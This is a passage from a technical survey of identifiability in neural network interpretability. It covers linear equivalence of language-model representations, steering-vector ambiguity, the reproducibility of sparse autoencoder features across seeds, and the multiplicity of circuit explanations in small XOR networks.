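We can choose M different outputs y and use the difference vectors as the columns of two matrices, L and L′. The M equations then become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ doesn't depend on x.

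The argument uses each condition. The softmax form turns ratios of probabilities into dot products. Exact equality lets us set the two sides equal for every pair of outputs. Diversity requires M of the difference vectors to be linearly independent, which makes L and L′ invertible. This takes at least M + 1 possible outputs, so a classifier with ten classes and a final layer of 512 numbers fails the condition. Language models usually meet it. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, note that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than it has dimensions. They also note that comparable results for intermediate layers remain an open problem, and most interpretability research studies those layers.

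A preserves any property that depends only on straight lines, planes and dimensions, but it can change lengths and angles. If a flat boundary separates French texts from English ones in one model, a flat boundary also separates them in the other. If the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" is parallel to the step from "easy" to "easiest", it stays parallel. To see how an angle can change, suppose two inputs have f(x₁) = (1, 0) and f(x₂) = (0, 1), and a token has g = (2, 1), so the dot products are 2 and 1. Let A send (a, b) to (a + b, b). The activations become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the token vector becomes (2, −1). The dot products are still 2 and 1, but the cosine similarity of the two inputs rises from 0 to 0.71. If A sends (a, b) to (a + kb, b) instead, the cosine is k/√(k² + 1), which we can bring as close to 1 or −1 as we like by choosing k.

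In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) found the same problem in linear models trained with a penalty on large weights. For some of these models the cosine similarities aren't unique, and for others they depend on the penalty the modeller chose.

### Choosing an inner product

A cosine depends on an inner product, the rule that turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, and applying A to both vectors before taking the dot product is another. The predictions are the same in either case, so they give no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

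The gap matters when researchers compare a steering vector with the weights of a probe, a linear readout trained to detect a property. A steering vector v is a displacement of the activation, so it changes to Av. A probe's weights w change to A⁻ᵀw, because the readout must give the same number as before. If both vectors are (0, 1) in the example above, they become (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Yao and colleagues prove that no nonzero rule for converting probes into displacements works under every invertible A, so researchers have to choose an inner product first.

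Kiho Park and colleagues proposed choosing the inner product by meaning. Their causal inner product makes two concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical number. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, the purpose is to give probing and steering a common geometry. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the proposal as a choice of an invertible matrix A and a shift of the token vectors, and notes that the model's output distribution is the same for every such choice. Interventions on the final activation don't distinguish between these choices either, because adding v before the change of coordinates has the same effect as adding Av after it.

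Golechha and colleagues object that the resulting right angles may reveal little about the model. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size, so almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular. Whitening, a transformation that gives a set of vectors equal variance in every direction, can produce the same pattern. A simpler worry is that for any list of linearly independent concept vectors, some A makes all of them exactly perpendicular, so right angles are no evidence if we chose the inner product to obtain them. If we fix the inner product beforehand by some other rule and test new pairs of concepts, including related ones that should not be perpendicular, the claim becomes substantive in Poincaré's sense because it can fail.

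### What equivalent language models share

If the diversity condition fails, equal predictions determine even less about the activations. Suppose activations have three coordinates, but the differences between token vectors all lie in the plane of the first two. The third coordinate of f(x) is then multiplied by zero in every difference between logits. We could replace it with the square of the first coordinate without changing any probability, but no linear map would then relate the two models' activations.

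*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) characterises this case by separating the parts of the activations and token vectors that contribute to the dot product from the parts that don't. Two models give the same predictions if and only if their contributing parts are equal up to invertible linear maps. This holds even if one model has more dimensions than the other.

Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties all equivalent models must share. Take a text s and a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if one matrix and one shift convert the activation for s into the activation for s followed by q, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. A linear probe on s alone can then predict how the model would answer. The researchers prove that if this property involves only contributing parts, it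 holds either in every equivalent model or in none. The guarantee is weaker for parallel differences between token vectors, which must stay parallel only within the contributing part.

This leads to a puzzle that Marconato and colleagues raise. Researchers often display parallel differences by plotting the directions along which a model's vectors vary most. If the non-contributing parts were large and distorted, as the theorem permits, they would dominate such plots and hide the parallels, yet the parallels are visible. Perhaps these models satisfy diversity, or perhaps training tends to produce well-behaved members of the equivalence class. If the second explanation is right, part of the regularity that researchers see comes from how networks learn and would not follow from equal predictions alone.

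### Nearly equal predictions

Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can make nearly equal predictions without having nearly equivalent representations. This matters because separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. They measure how close the predictions are by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the probability the first model gives each output.

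KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so large relative differences between unlikely tokens barely affect it. Suppose two models both give "cat" a probability of 0.999. The first gives "dog" 0.0009 and "truck" 0.0001, and the second reverses those two. Their KL divergence is only about 0.002, but the activation leans towards "dog" in the first model and towards "truck" in the second. Nielsen and colleagues use this effect to build pairs of models by rearranging which clusters of activations lie next to each other. As they lengthened the token vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001. That correlation is 1 when two sets of activations differ only by an invertible linear map.

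Two of their trained image classifiers had the same architecture and almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships while the other placed them between cars and horses. The correlation was 0.55. However, the divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. The pair shows only that similar performance doesn't guarantee similar representations, which is a weaker result than the theorem.

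Some results are more encouraging. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance between models, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary. This distance takes full account of unlikely outputs. They prove that models close by this measure have similar representations, although the trained image classifiers were too far apart for the guarantee to apply. In small synthetic tasks, the representations of networks of width 256 were more alike than those of networks of width 16. Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to being linearly equivalent with more data, larger networks and longer training.

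### Why independence is not enough

Requiring the features to be statistically independent might help choose among the remaining descriptions. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this assumption to try to recover hidden sources from their mixtures. If the mixing is linear and at most one source has a normal distribution, ICA recovers the sources up to order and scale. It could then remove the freedom in A if the features were independent and there were no more features than dimensions.

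When the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, statistical independence is no longer enough to identify the sources. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA has infinitely many solutions without further assumptions. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a related result in 2019 for methods that try to learn separate factors from unlabelled data.

We can see why with two independent sources that have continuous distributions. We stretch each one separately so that it has a standard normal distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and undo the stretching. Rotation leaves a pair of independent standard normal variables independent and standard normal, so the new sources are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones. But each new source blends both originals. A mixing function that reverses these steps and then applies the original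 mixing turns the new sources into exactly the same data. Almost any other angle would work too, and collecting more data wouldn't help us tell the two sets of sources apart.

The usual remedy is an assumption that blended sources would violate. Suppose there are two normally distributed sources, and we know which of two periods each observation comes from. The first source has variance 1 in the first period and 4 in the second, while the other always has variance 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the covariance of the two blends is half the difference between the sources' variances, which is 0 in the first period but 1.5 in the second. Requiring independence within each period therefore rules out the rotation. Identifiability proofs of this kind generally require an extra variable, such as time or a class label, that changes the sources in enough different ways. Roeder and colleagues say that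 their diversity condition resembles this requirement. Other proofs restrict the mixing function or use interventions on the sources. One can also assume that few sources are active at once.

### Steering vectors

Steering vectors can be ambiguous even in a single network with frozen weights, whereas the ambiguities so far involve more than one network or more than one mixing function. Suppose everything after a certain layer depends on its activation h = (h₁, h₂, h₃) only through the two numbers h₁ + h₃ and h₂ + h₃. Adding (1, 0, 0) raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding (6, 5, −5) does the same, because the two vectors differ by 5 × (1, 1, −1), which changes neither number. The two vectors point in directions about 50° apart, but adding either one gives exactly the same output, however nonlinear the later layers are.

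*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* extends this argument to transformers by approximation. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's output scores change with small changes in an activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv for any steering vector v, so to a first approximation v and v + v₀ steer the model identically.

It is less clear whether real models have such directions. A language model has more tokens than dimensions, so J could respond to every direction. J also differs from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would need to have no effect for any prompt. Normalisation is another obstacle, because adding a part that later blocks don't use can still shrink the part they do use. If the used part of an activation has length 5 and we add a perpendicular unused part of length 12, the total length becomes 13, and RMSNorm shrinks the used part to 5/13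 of its former size. The paper estimates the number of ignored directions from how activations vary, and finds that about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions account for nearly all the variation. But later layers may respond strongly to changes along a direction in which activations rarely vary.

The experiments also allow a less dramatic interpretation. When the researchers added random perpendicular vectors to v, automatic classifiers for formality, sentiment and other traits detected little difference in the text, but the model's raw scores changed a great deal. For formality in Llama, steering moved the scores by a distance of 119, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v moved them by another 64. The researchers stress that replacing v with a random vector of that length moved the scores further still. This would happen even if the model ignored no direction, because replacing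 v changes the activation by about √2 times as much as adding a perpendicular vector does. From that alone, the ratio of the smaller shift in scores to the larger should be about 0.71, and for Qwen, the other model, the ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

In one comparison, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had similar effects. They may belong to one large equivalence class, or neither may have changed the sentiment classifier's output much. The experiments support the claim that a trait classifier can't single out one steering vector, but they don't show that the vectors are interchangeable for the model's full output.

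The table lists what stays free in each case and what the equivalent versions still have in common.

| Case | What stays free | What the equivalent versions share |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer, same function | Order and positive scale of the hidden units | Which inputs activate each unit |
| Residual stream, gains folded in | Any rotation or reflection, and one overall positive scale | Angles and ratios of lengths within the stream |
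| Queries and keys in a standard attention head | Any invertible matrix; fewer if the head encodes position by rotation | Dot products of queries with keys |
| Last layer, equal predictions, diversity holds | Any invertible matrix A | Flat boundaries, parallel differences, dimensions of subspaces |
| Last layer, equal predictions, diversity fails | A, plus any distortion of the non-contributing parts | Linear properties of the contributing parts |
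| Last layer, small KL divergence | Possibly the whole arrangement of clusters | No guaranteed linear relation |
| Independent sources, unrestricted nonlinear mixing | Infinitely many blends of the sources | The distribution of the data |
| Steering vector, frozen network | Any component that never affects later computation | The effect on the output |

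## Does sparsity single out one set of features?

Interpretability researchers mostly rely on sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are active at once, to rule out blended features. Sparse autoencoders build this assumption into their training. Sparsity can in theory determine a whole dictionary of features, but dictionaries trained on the same activations only partly match in practice.

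### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, which has one number for each entry in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

The decoder multiplies each dictionary entry dᵢ by its number and adds everything up, together with a fixed offset:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K + b_dec.

An entry is active when its number is above zero. In the original design, training minimises

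‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_K|).

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, pushes most of the numbers to zero. A larger λ gives sparser codes but worse reconstructions. A newer design, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest numbers in each code and sets the rest to zero.

Developers usually fix the length of every entry at 1. Without this rule, scale could move freely between the entries and the code, as Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) explain in *PHYSSAE* for SAEs trained on physics networks. Halving every zᵢ and doubling every dᵢ would lower the penalty while leaving x̂ unchanged.

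### Many codes for one activation

An SAE's dictionary usually has far more entries than the activation has dimensions. This creates a new ambiguity, because the same activation can be written as different combinations of entries. For example, if the dictionary for a plane contains e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and d = (e₁ + e₂)/√2, then the activation (3, 1) equals both 3e₁ + e₂ and 2e₁ + √2d. More generally, (3 − t)e₁ + (1 − t)e₂ + √2td equals (3, 1) for every value of t. A dictionary of 16,384 entries for activations with 768 dimensions leaves at least 15,616 free parameters like t.

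Requiring sparsity rules out most of these codes, but sometimes leaves more than one. The codes 3e₁ + e₂ and 2e₁ + √2d both have two active entries, so a limit of two allows both. The L1 penalty is lower for the second code, whose coefficients add up to 3.41 rather than 4. Whether the two codes are equally sparse therefore depends on how we measure sparsity.

The spark of a dictionary can show when limiting the number of active entries is enough to make an activation's code unique. It is the smallest number of entries that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. The three entries above have spark 3, since any two are independent but e₁ + e₂ − √2d = 0. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the classical rule that if the spark exceeds 2m, an activation has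 at most one code with m or fewer active entries. If it had two different codes, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2m entries that equals zero, which is impossible when the spark is above 2m.

In the plane, one-entry codes are unique because the spark, 3, is more than twice the number of entries. For example, 2√2d is the only one-entry code for (2, 2). Two-entry codes would need a spark above 4 to be unique, and (3, 1) has more than one two-entry code.

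In 768 dimensions the spark can be as high as 769, and a dictionary of random directions almost certainly reaches this value. But if one entry lies in the plane of two others, the spark falls to 3, however large the dictionary is. The rule then guarantees nothing for codes with two or more active entries, and SAEs typically use dozens. Wang and colleagues note that computing the spark is NP-hard, so researchers can't simply check it for a large dictionary. SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, so an entry very close to the plane of two others does almost as much harm as one exactly in it.

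### From unique codes to a unique dictionary

The spark rule guarantees a unique code once we know the dictionary. But an SAE also has to learn the dictionary, and the rule doesn't show whether only one dictionary fits the data.

Suppose only one of e₁, e₂ and d is active at a time. The activations then lie on three lines. Any dictionary with one-entry codes must contain an entry along each line, so the data determine the dictionary. If two entries can be active at once, the activations fill the plane, and almost any two directions can reconstruct them all with two-entry codes.

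*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts to SAEs a general theorem that Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved in 2015. If the dictionary has K entries and each code has at most k active ones, then some set of k × C(K, k)² codes produces activations that determine the dictionary, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from K. Any two dictionaries that meet the spark condition and rebuild these activations exactly, with at most k active entries each time, are the same apart from order and scale.

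The number of activations grows extremely fast, from 940,800 with K = 16 and k = 3 to about 10¹³³ with K = 16,384 and k = 20. The theorem shows only that this many well-chosen activations are enough, and fewer may do. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 activations from a known dictionary of 16 entries, and their TopK SAEs recovered it with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty.

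Song and colleagues argue that training pushes a TopK SAE towards the conditions of the theorem. To meet them, the SAE must reconstruct its data without error, and encoding an activation rebuilt from any sparse code must return that code. This second property implies the spark condition, because if two sparse codes produced the same activation, the encoder could return only one of them. However, SAEs trained on language models have substantial reconstruction error, so the theorem explains why they might agree but does not guarantee that they will.

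### What happens when only the seed changes

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that SAE training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose made a more detailed comparison. They matched the entries of two SAEs, which have no natural order, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and counted an entry as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

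Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their entries. The unshared portion shrank slowly as more SAEs were trained, and with nine, about 35% of an SAE's entries still had no counterpart in any of the others. Some unshared entries had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and an automatic test gave this description a score of 0.87 out of 1. The cosine similarity between this entry and the one it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10.

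Song and colleagues reported much higher consistency, measured as the average cosine between paired decoder entries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each entry reappeared in other runs. All results in the table are for TopK SAEs.

| Study | Network and location | Entries | Matching | Agreement |
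|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, sixth feed-forward layer | 32,768 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder, cosine at least 0.7 | 42% of entries shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, a feed-forward layer | 131,000 | Same | 30% of entries shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream, layer 8 | 16,384 | One-to-one, decoder only | Average cosine 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream, layer 12 | 65,536 | Same | Average cosine 0.79 |
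| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | 16,384 | Most similar decoder entry, cosine at least 0.7 | An entry reappears in about 75% of other runs on average |

Part of the difference comes from the measure. An average cosine of 0.82 describes how similar the paired entries are, not what share of entries have a counterpart. If 80% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.3, the average would be 0.82, although a fifth of the entries had no real match. Paulo and Belrose also set a stricter test by requiring the encoders to agree.

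About 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs on Pythia had a cosine above 0.58, so most entries had a close partner. The SAEs also differed between the two studies. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the highest consistency. For Pythia this was k = 20, the sparsest TopK setting they tried, with a dictionary half the size of Paulo and Belrose's. Both choices should have raised agreement, because Paulo and Belrose found that it falls as the dictionary grows and as more entries are active at once. But they also found that longer training increases agreement, and they trained on 8 billion tokens while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million, which makes the gap more surprising.

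Studies conflict on whether the L1 penalty makes SAEs agree more across runs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with this penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same. In Song and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, however, the L1 design had the lowest average cosine similarity, 0.47. Many of its entries were hardly ever active, and there is little reason to expect entries that receive little training to match across runs. This may explain some of the conflict between the studies, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

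All three studies found that frequently active entries tend to be more reproducible. In Song and colleagues' Pythia experiment, the average cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. Experiments with artificial data suggest that this happens because, when there are many more features than dictionary entries, common features take up most of the entries, and the rare features that fill the rest vary from run to run. A high average can therefore hide poor reproducibility among rare features, which may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to find.

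### Splitting and absorption

Like the seed, the size of the dictionary is an arbitrary choice, and different sizes give different features. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes and concluded that SAE features are not canonical units, meaning they don't form a complete list of features that can't be divided further. As Paulo and Belrose describe this work, several more specific features in a large SAE may replace a single feature in a small one. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary might have one entry for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate entries for commas and full stops.

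Training a larger SAE does not necessarily bring us closer to indivisible features. Leask and colleagues also trained a "meta-SAE" on the entries of one dictionary to break them into parts. Features that looked basic in one dictionary turned out to be combinations of features in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard features as categories that can be divided further.

In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a related problem called absorption. An SAE may have an entry for words that start with the letter L and another for the word "lion". We would expect both to activate on "lion", but the specific entry can prevent the general one from activating.

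The three entries in the plane show why training can produce this result. Let e₁ stand for "starts with L" and e₂ for everything else the network represents about the word "lion", so that the activation for "lion" is (1, 1). The code e₁ + e₂ has two active entries and an L1 penalty of 2 (before multiplying by λ). The code √2d has one active entry and a penalty of 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so the loss is lower if the SAE has an entry for "lion" and leaves "starts with L" inactive. Anyone who then uses the "starts with L" entry to detect words starting with L will miss "lion". The network's activation may still contain the "starts with L" feature, and later layers may still use it.

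Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption causes most of the disagreement between seeds, because absorption becomes more common with longer training while the disagreement between them decreases. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although they caution that the available test was not designed for feed-forward layers.

### Unstable features in reproducible subspaces

When a feature fails to reappear, the new SAE may have missed that part of the activations or described it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues set out to distinguish these cases. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In their main experiment, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

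Stable features contributed most to the SAE's reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them, and separately removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for the unstable ones' weaker and less frequent activity. Removing the stable features still harmed the reconstruction much more, and also damaged GPT-2's predictions more when the researchers put the reconstruction back into the network. Unstable features often responded to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

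The directions of the unstable features were still concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space rather than spread at random, and the subspace that best fitted them in one run also fitted the unstable features of other runs well. The effective dimension of that part was about 60% of the full space's dimension, so an unrelated direction would have around 60% of its squared length inside it. Agreement between such large subspaces is therefore weak evidence by itself. The comparison also covered smaller subspaces, where chance would produce less overlap.

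An artificial example shows how a subspace can be reproducible when its features are not. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary with 80 features spread through 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the dictionary's spark is at most 3. The SAEs could find the plane, but sparsity did not determine which directions they used within it.

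Real unstable features may arise in the same way, though Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove this for every one. With more training, the unstable share in the main setting fell at first, then levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. If unstable features do arise this way, researchers could reasonably report the shared subspace as a finding about the network and treat the individual directions within it as a choice of axes.

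### Designs for more identifiable autoencoders

Most proposals for reducing this ambiguity add a constraint that fewer dictionaries satisfy. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* starts from the observation that a reproducible dictionary does not guarantee reproducible codes. In its proof, two pairs of dictionary entries lie in the same plane. Either pair can reconstruct every activation in that plane, so two encoders can share the dictionary and have the same reconstruction error but activate different entries.

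The paper therefore requires an approximate isometry, meaning that a code and the vector it describes have nearly the same length. In the plane example, the combination e₁ + e₂ − √2d fails badly, because the code (1, 1, −√2) has length 2 and the vector has length 0. Checking every combination is infeasible for a large dictionary, so the paper requires the property only for entries that appear in some pair of observed codes. Two runs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes if this property holds, the data are varied enough, and the reconstruction error is low. While checking this proof in Lean, a language for machine-verified mathematics, the researchers found that their assumption about varied data was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

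The experiments changed the standard TopK SAE step by step. One measure was the overlap between two runs' sets of active entries, calculated as the number of entries in both sets divided by the number in either. On Pythia 160M, the standard design had an overlap of 0.40. Allowing negative numbers in the code raised it to 0.63, but reconstruction error rose from 0.166 to 0.177, and the SAE did worse on a test of removing spurious correlations. Adding a loss term that encourages the isometry lowered the overlap to 0.53. A more powerful encoder then gave the lowest error, 0.148, but an overlap of only 0.38. On the simpler of two artificial datasets, this last version was almost perfectly reproducible, with an overlap of 0.997. The researchers suspect that training on real activations stops at different imperfect solutions in different runs.

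Wang and colleagues give the dictionary an order. They train their SAE to reconstruct each activation from the first entry alone, then from the first two, and so on, so the most useful entries tend to come first. They argue that if the true features meet the spark condition and differ in how often they are active, the best solution recovers them in order. This argument assumes that the dictionary is unique, which also requires sufficiently varied data. On Gemma-2 2B, early entries were more reproducible than in comparable designs, but later ones were less so, and average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower. The method also needed more computing power and reconstructed activations slightly less well. If the chosen order is wrong for the data, it can suppress equally valid features.

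Thomas Fel and colleagues (2025) keep each dictionary entry within the range spanned by real activations. Song and colleagues warn that this constraint may limit what the dictionary can represent.

Changing the sparsity rule also has a large effect on how many features are unstable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, an SAE with an L1 penalty and about 62 active entries had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with 64. JumpReLU, a design in which each entry has its own learned threshold, had fewer unstable features than TopK without explaining less variance. It explained 90% of the variance with 4% unstable features, while a TopK SAE that explained as much had 12%.

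Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones most likely to reappear as the starting point for a new dictionary. After brief further training, the dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. The method requires training several SAEs first. The further training also made some features less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions can still help with reconstruction.

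### Agreement between runs and the true features

Reproducibility is necessary for recovering the true features, if there are any, but not sufficient. If every entry in two dictionaries lies within 18 degrees of its true feature (a cosine of about 0.95), matching entries must lie within 36 degrees of each other (a cosine of about 0.81). So if matching entries from two runs are further apart than this, at least one of them is more than 18 degrees from the true feature.

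This reasoning applies to whole dictionaries, and a dictionary with more entries than there are true features can contain all of those features and still vary between runs. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 entries on artificial data generated from 80 features. The entries that best matched the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to them, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77 because different runs filled the spare entries differently. A researcher who saw only the similarity between runs would underestimate how well the SAEs had recovered the true features.

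SAEs can also agree with one another more closely than they match the true features. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary TopK SAEs on artificial data with 100 known features. The learned dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with one another but only 0.48 with the true dictionary. This can happen because every run minimises the same loss and can therefore produce the same errors. If absorption lowers the loss, for instance, every seed may produce a "starts with L" entry that does not activate on "lion".

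Runs can also agree because they started from the same initial values. When Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on two different text collections with the same seed, the dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 and almost identical orders. They suspect that later entries had barely moved from their initial values. A similar problem may affect a study that matched features across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. The developers of the SAEs used in that study told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE had started from the same seed.

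Even closely matched directions may not have the same effect on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many pass a test based on the network's output. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed the output test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

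## How many circuits explain the same behaviour equally well?

A dictionary of features describes what a network represents, while a circuit describes which of its parts produce a behaviour. Researchers often judge a circuit by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. In a network with only a few neurons, they can calculate this error for every possible circuit and count how many have an error of zero. Language models have far too many possible circuits for that, so researchers can only compare the ones their search methods return.

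### Checking every candidate

Méloux and colleagues did this count on small networks trained to compute logic gates. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They searched in two directions. Starting with circuits, they ran every subset of the network's neurons and connections by itself and kept those with zero error. They then tried to read each remaining circuit as a series of logic gates. For each neuron, they looked for a threshold above which activations could count as 1 and below which they could count as 0, and checked which gate this produced. If a neuron allowed several thresholds or gates, each one started a new interpretation.

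They started with an algorithm, a formula for XOR, and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps, testing the match with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The second search covered only two formulas but found 159 perfect minimal mappings, not counting any mapping contained in another.

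A circuit can easily match XOR by chance. Only 16 functions turn two binary inputs into one binary output, so a circuit that computed one of them at random would match XOR on all four clean inputs one time in 16. This helps explain why so many circuits match XOR, but not why each has hundreds of interpretations.

### Two readings of the same neurons

For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a single circuit. The circuit has two neurons in the first hidden layer, N1 and N2, and two in the second, N3 and N4.

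In one interpretation, N1 has a threshold of −0.003 and means "not both inputs are 1". N2 has a threshold of 0.693 and means "neither input is 1". N3 computes "if not both, then neither", which is false only when exactly one input is 1. The output neuron negates this, which gives XOR.

Another interpretation uses thresholds of 0.321 for N1 and 0.230 for N2, so that N1 means "neither" and N2 means "not both". The formula is the same, but its two steps are swapped between the neurons.

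| Inputs that are 1 | First reading: N1, N2 | Second reading: N1, N2 | N3 in both readings | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both readings are possible because the activations of N1 and N2 each have at least three levels. They are highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. A single threshold can separate either the highest or the lowest level from the rest.

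The readings predict different results if we change only N1. Suppose both inputs are 0, and we replace N1's activation with the one it has when a single input is 1. In the first reading, N1 means "not both", which remains true, so the output should stay at 0. In the second reading, "neither" becomes false, so the output should change to 1. At least one prediction must be wrong, but the consistency test that both readings passed doesn't include this intervention.

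### Relabellings and real conflicts

Many of the other differences are much less serious. The 24 interpretations use only six sets of thresholds, with four combinations of gates for each. On any ordinary input, the four interpretations that share a set of thresholds give each neuron the same value, 0 or 1.

For example, with its threshold at 0.777, N4 can compute either "N1 or N2" or just "N1". In the first reading above, these gates differ only when N1 is 0 and N2 is 1. That combination would require both inputs to be 1 and neither to be 1, so it never occurs on ordinary inputs. The choice of gate is therefore indifferent in Poincaré's sense for tests on ordinary inputs, but it could matter if someone forced the two neurons into that state.

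Renaming gates can't remove the differences between the six sets of thresholds, because at least one neuron has a different value on an ordinary input. But part of the conflict comes from allowing only two values per neuron. The statement "N1 falls as more inputs are 1" is true of the network and agrees with both readings in the table, but it doesn't settle which of N1's distinctions the later neurons use.

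The search that starts with algorithms also leaves some duplicates. Méloux and colleagues exclude swaps of 0 and 1 when they interpret circuits, and they exclude some trivial variations of the formulas. Of the 56 XOR formulas they tried on this network, four fitted, with 12 mappings in total, but two of the four were the other two with the intermediate values reversed. For instance, one formula combines "at least one" with "not both", while another uses the same neurons but combines "neither" with "both" and reverses the result. Counting each such pair once leaves six mappings.

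The published totals therefore overstate the number of conflicting explanations, perhaps by a large factor in circuits with many gates. They also omit some explanations, because the circuit search doesn't cover variables spread across several neurons. Even without the duplicates, both lists contain more than one explanation.

### What changes the count

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks. As they increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. The number of candidate circuits also grew, from 1,024 subsets of 10 connections at width 2 to about 1.1 trillion subsets of 40 connections at width 5. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because these experiments tested only circuits that left out more than 30%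 of the network.

No network had exactly one interpretation of one circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The counts fell as a network learned more gates at once, up to four gates, and showed no clear change beyond that. One plausible reason for the fall is that a network with several tasks has fewer spare neurons for each.

Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but each circuit then had about seven times as many interpretations, so the total rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a much lower loss slightly reduced the number of fitting algorithms but not the number of circuits. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations, so training isn't the only source of the ambiguity.

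*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar networks, also reports many more equivalent circuits in wider layers. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

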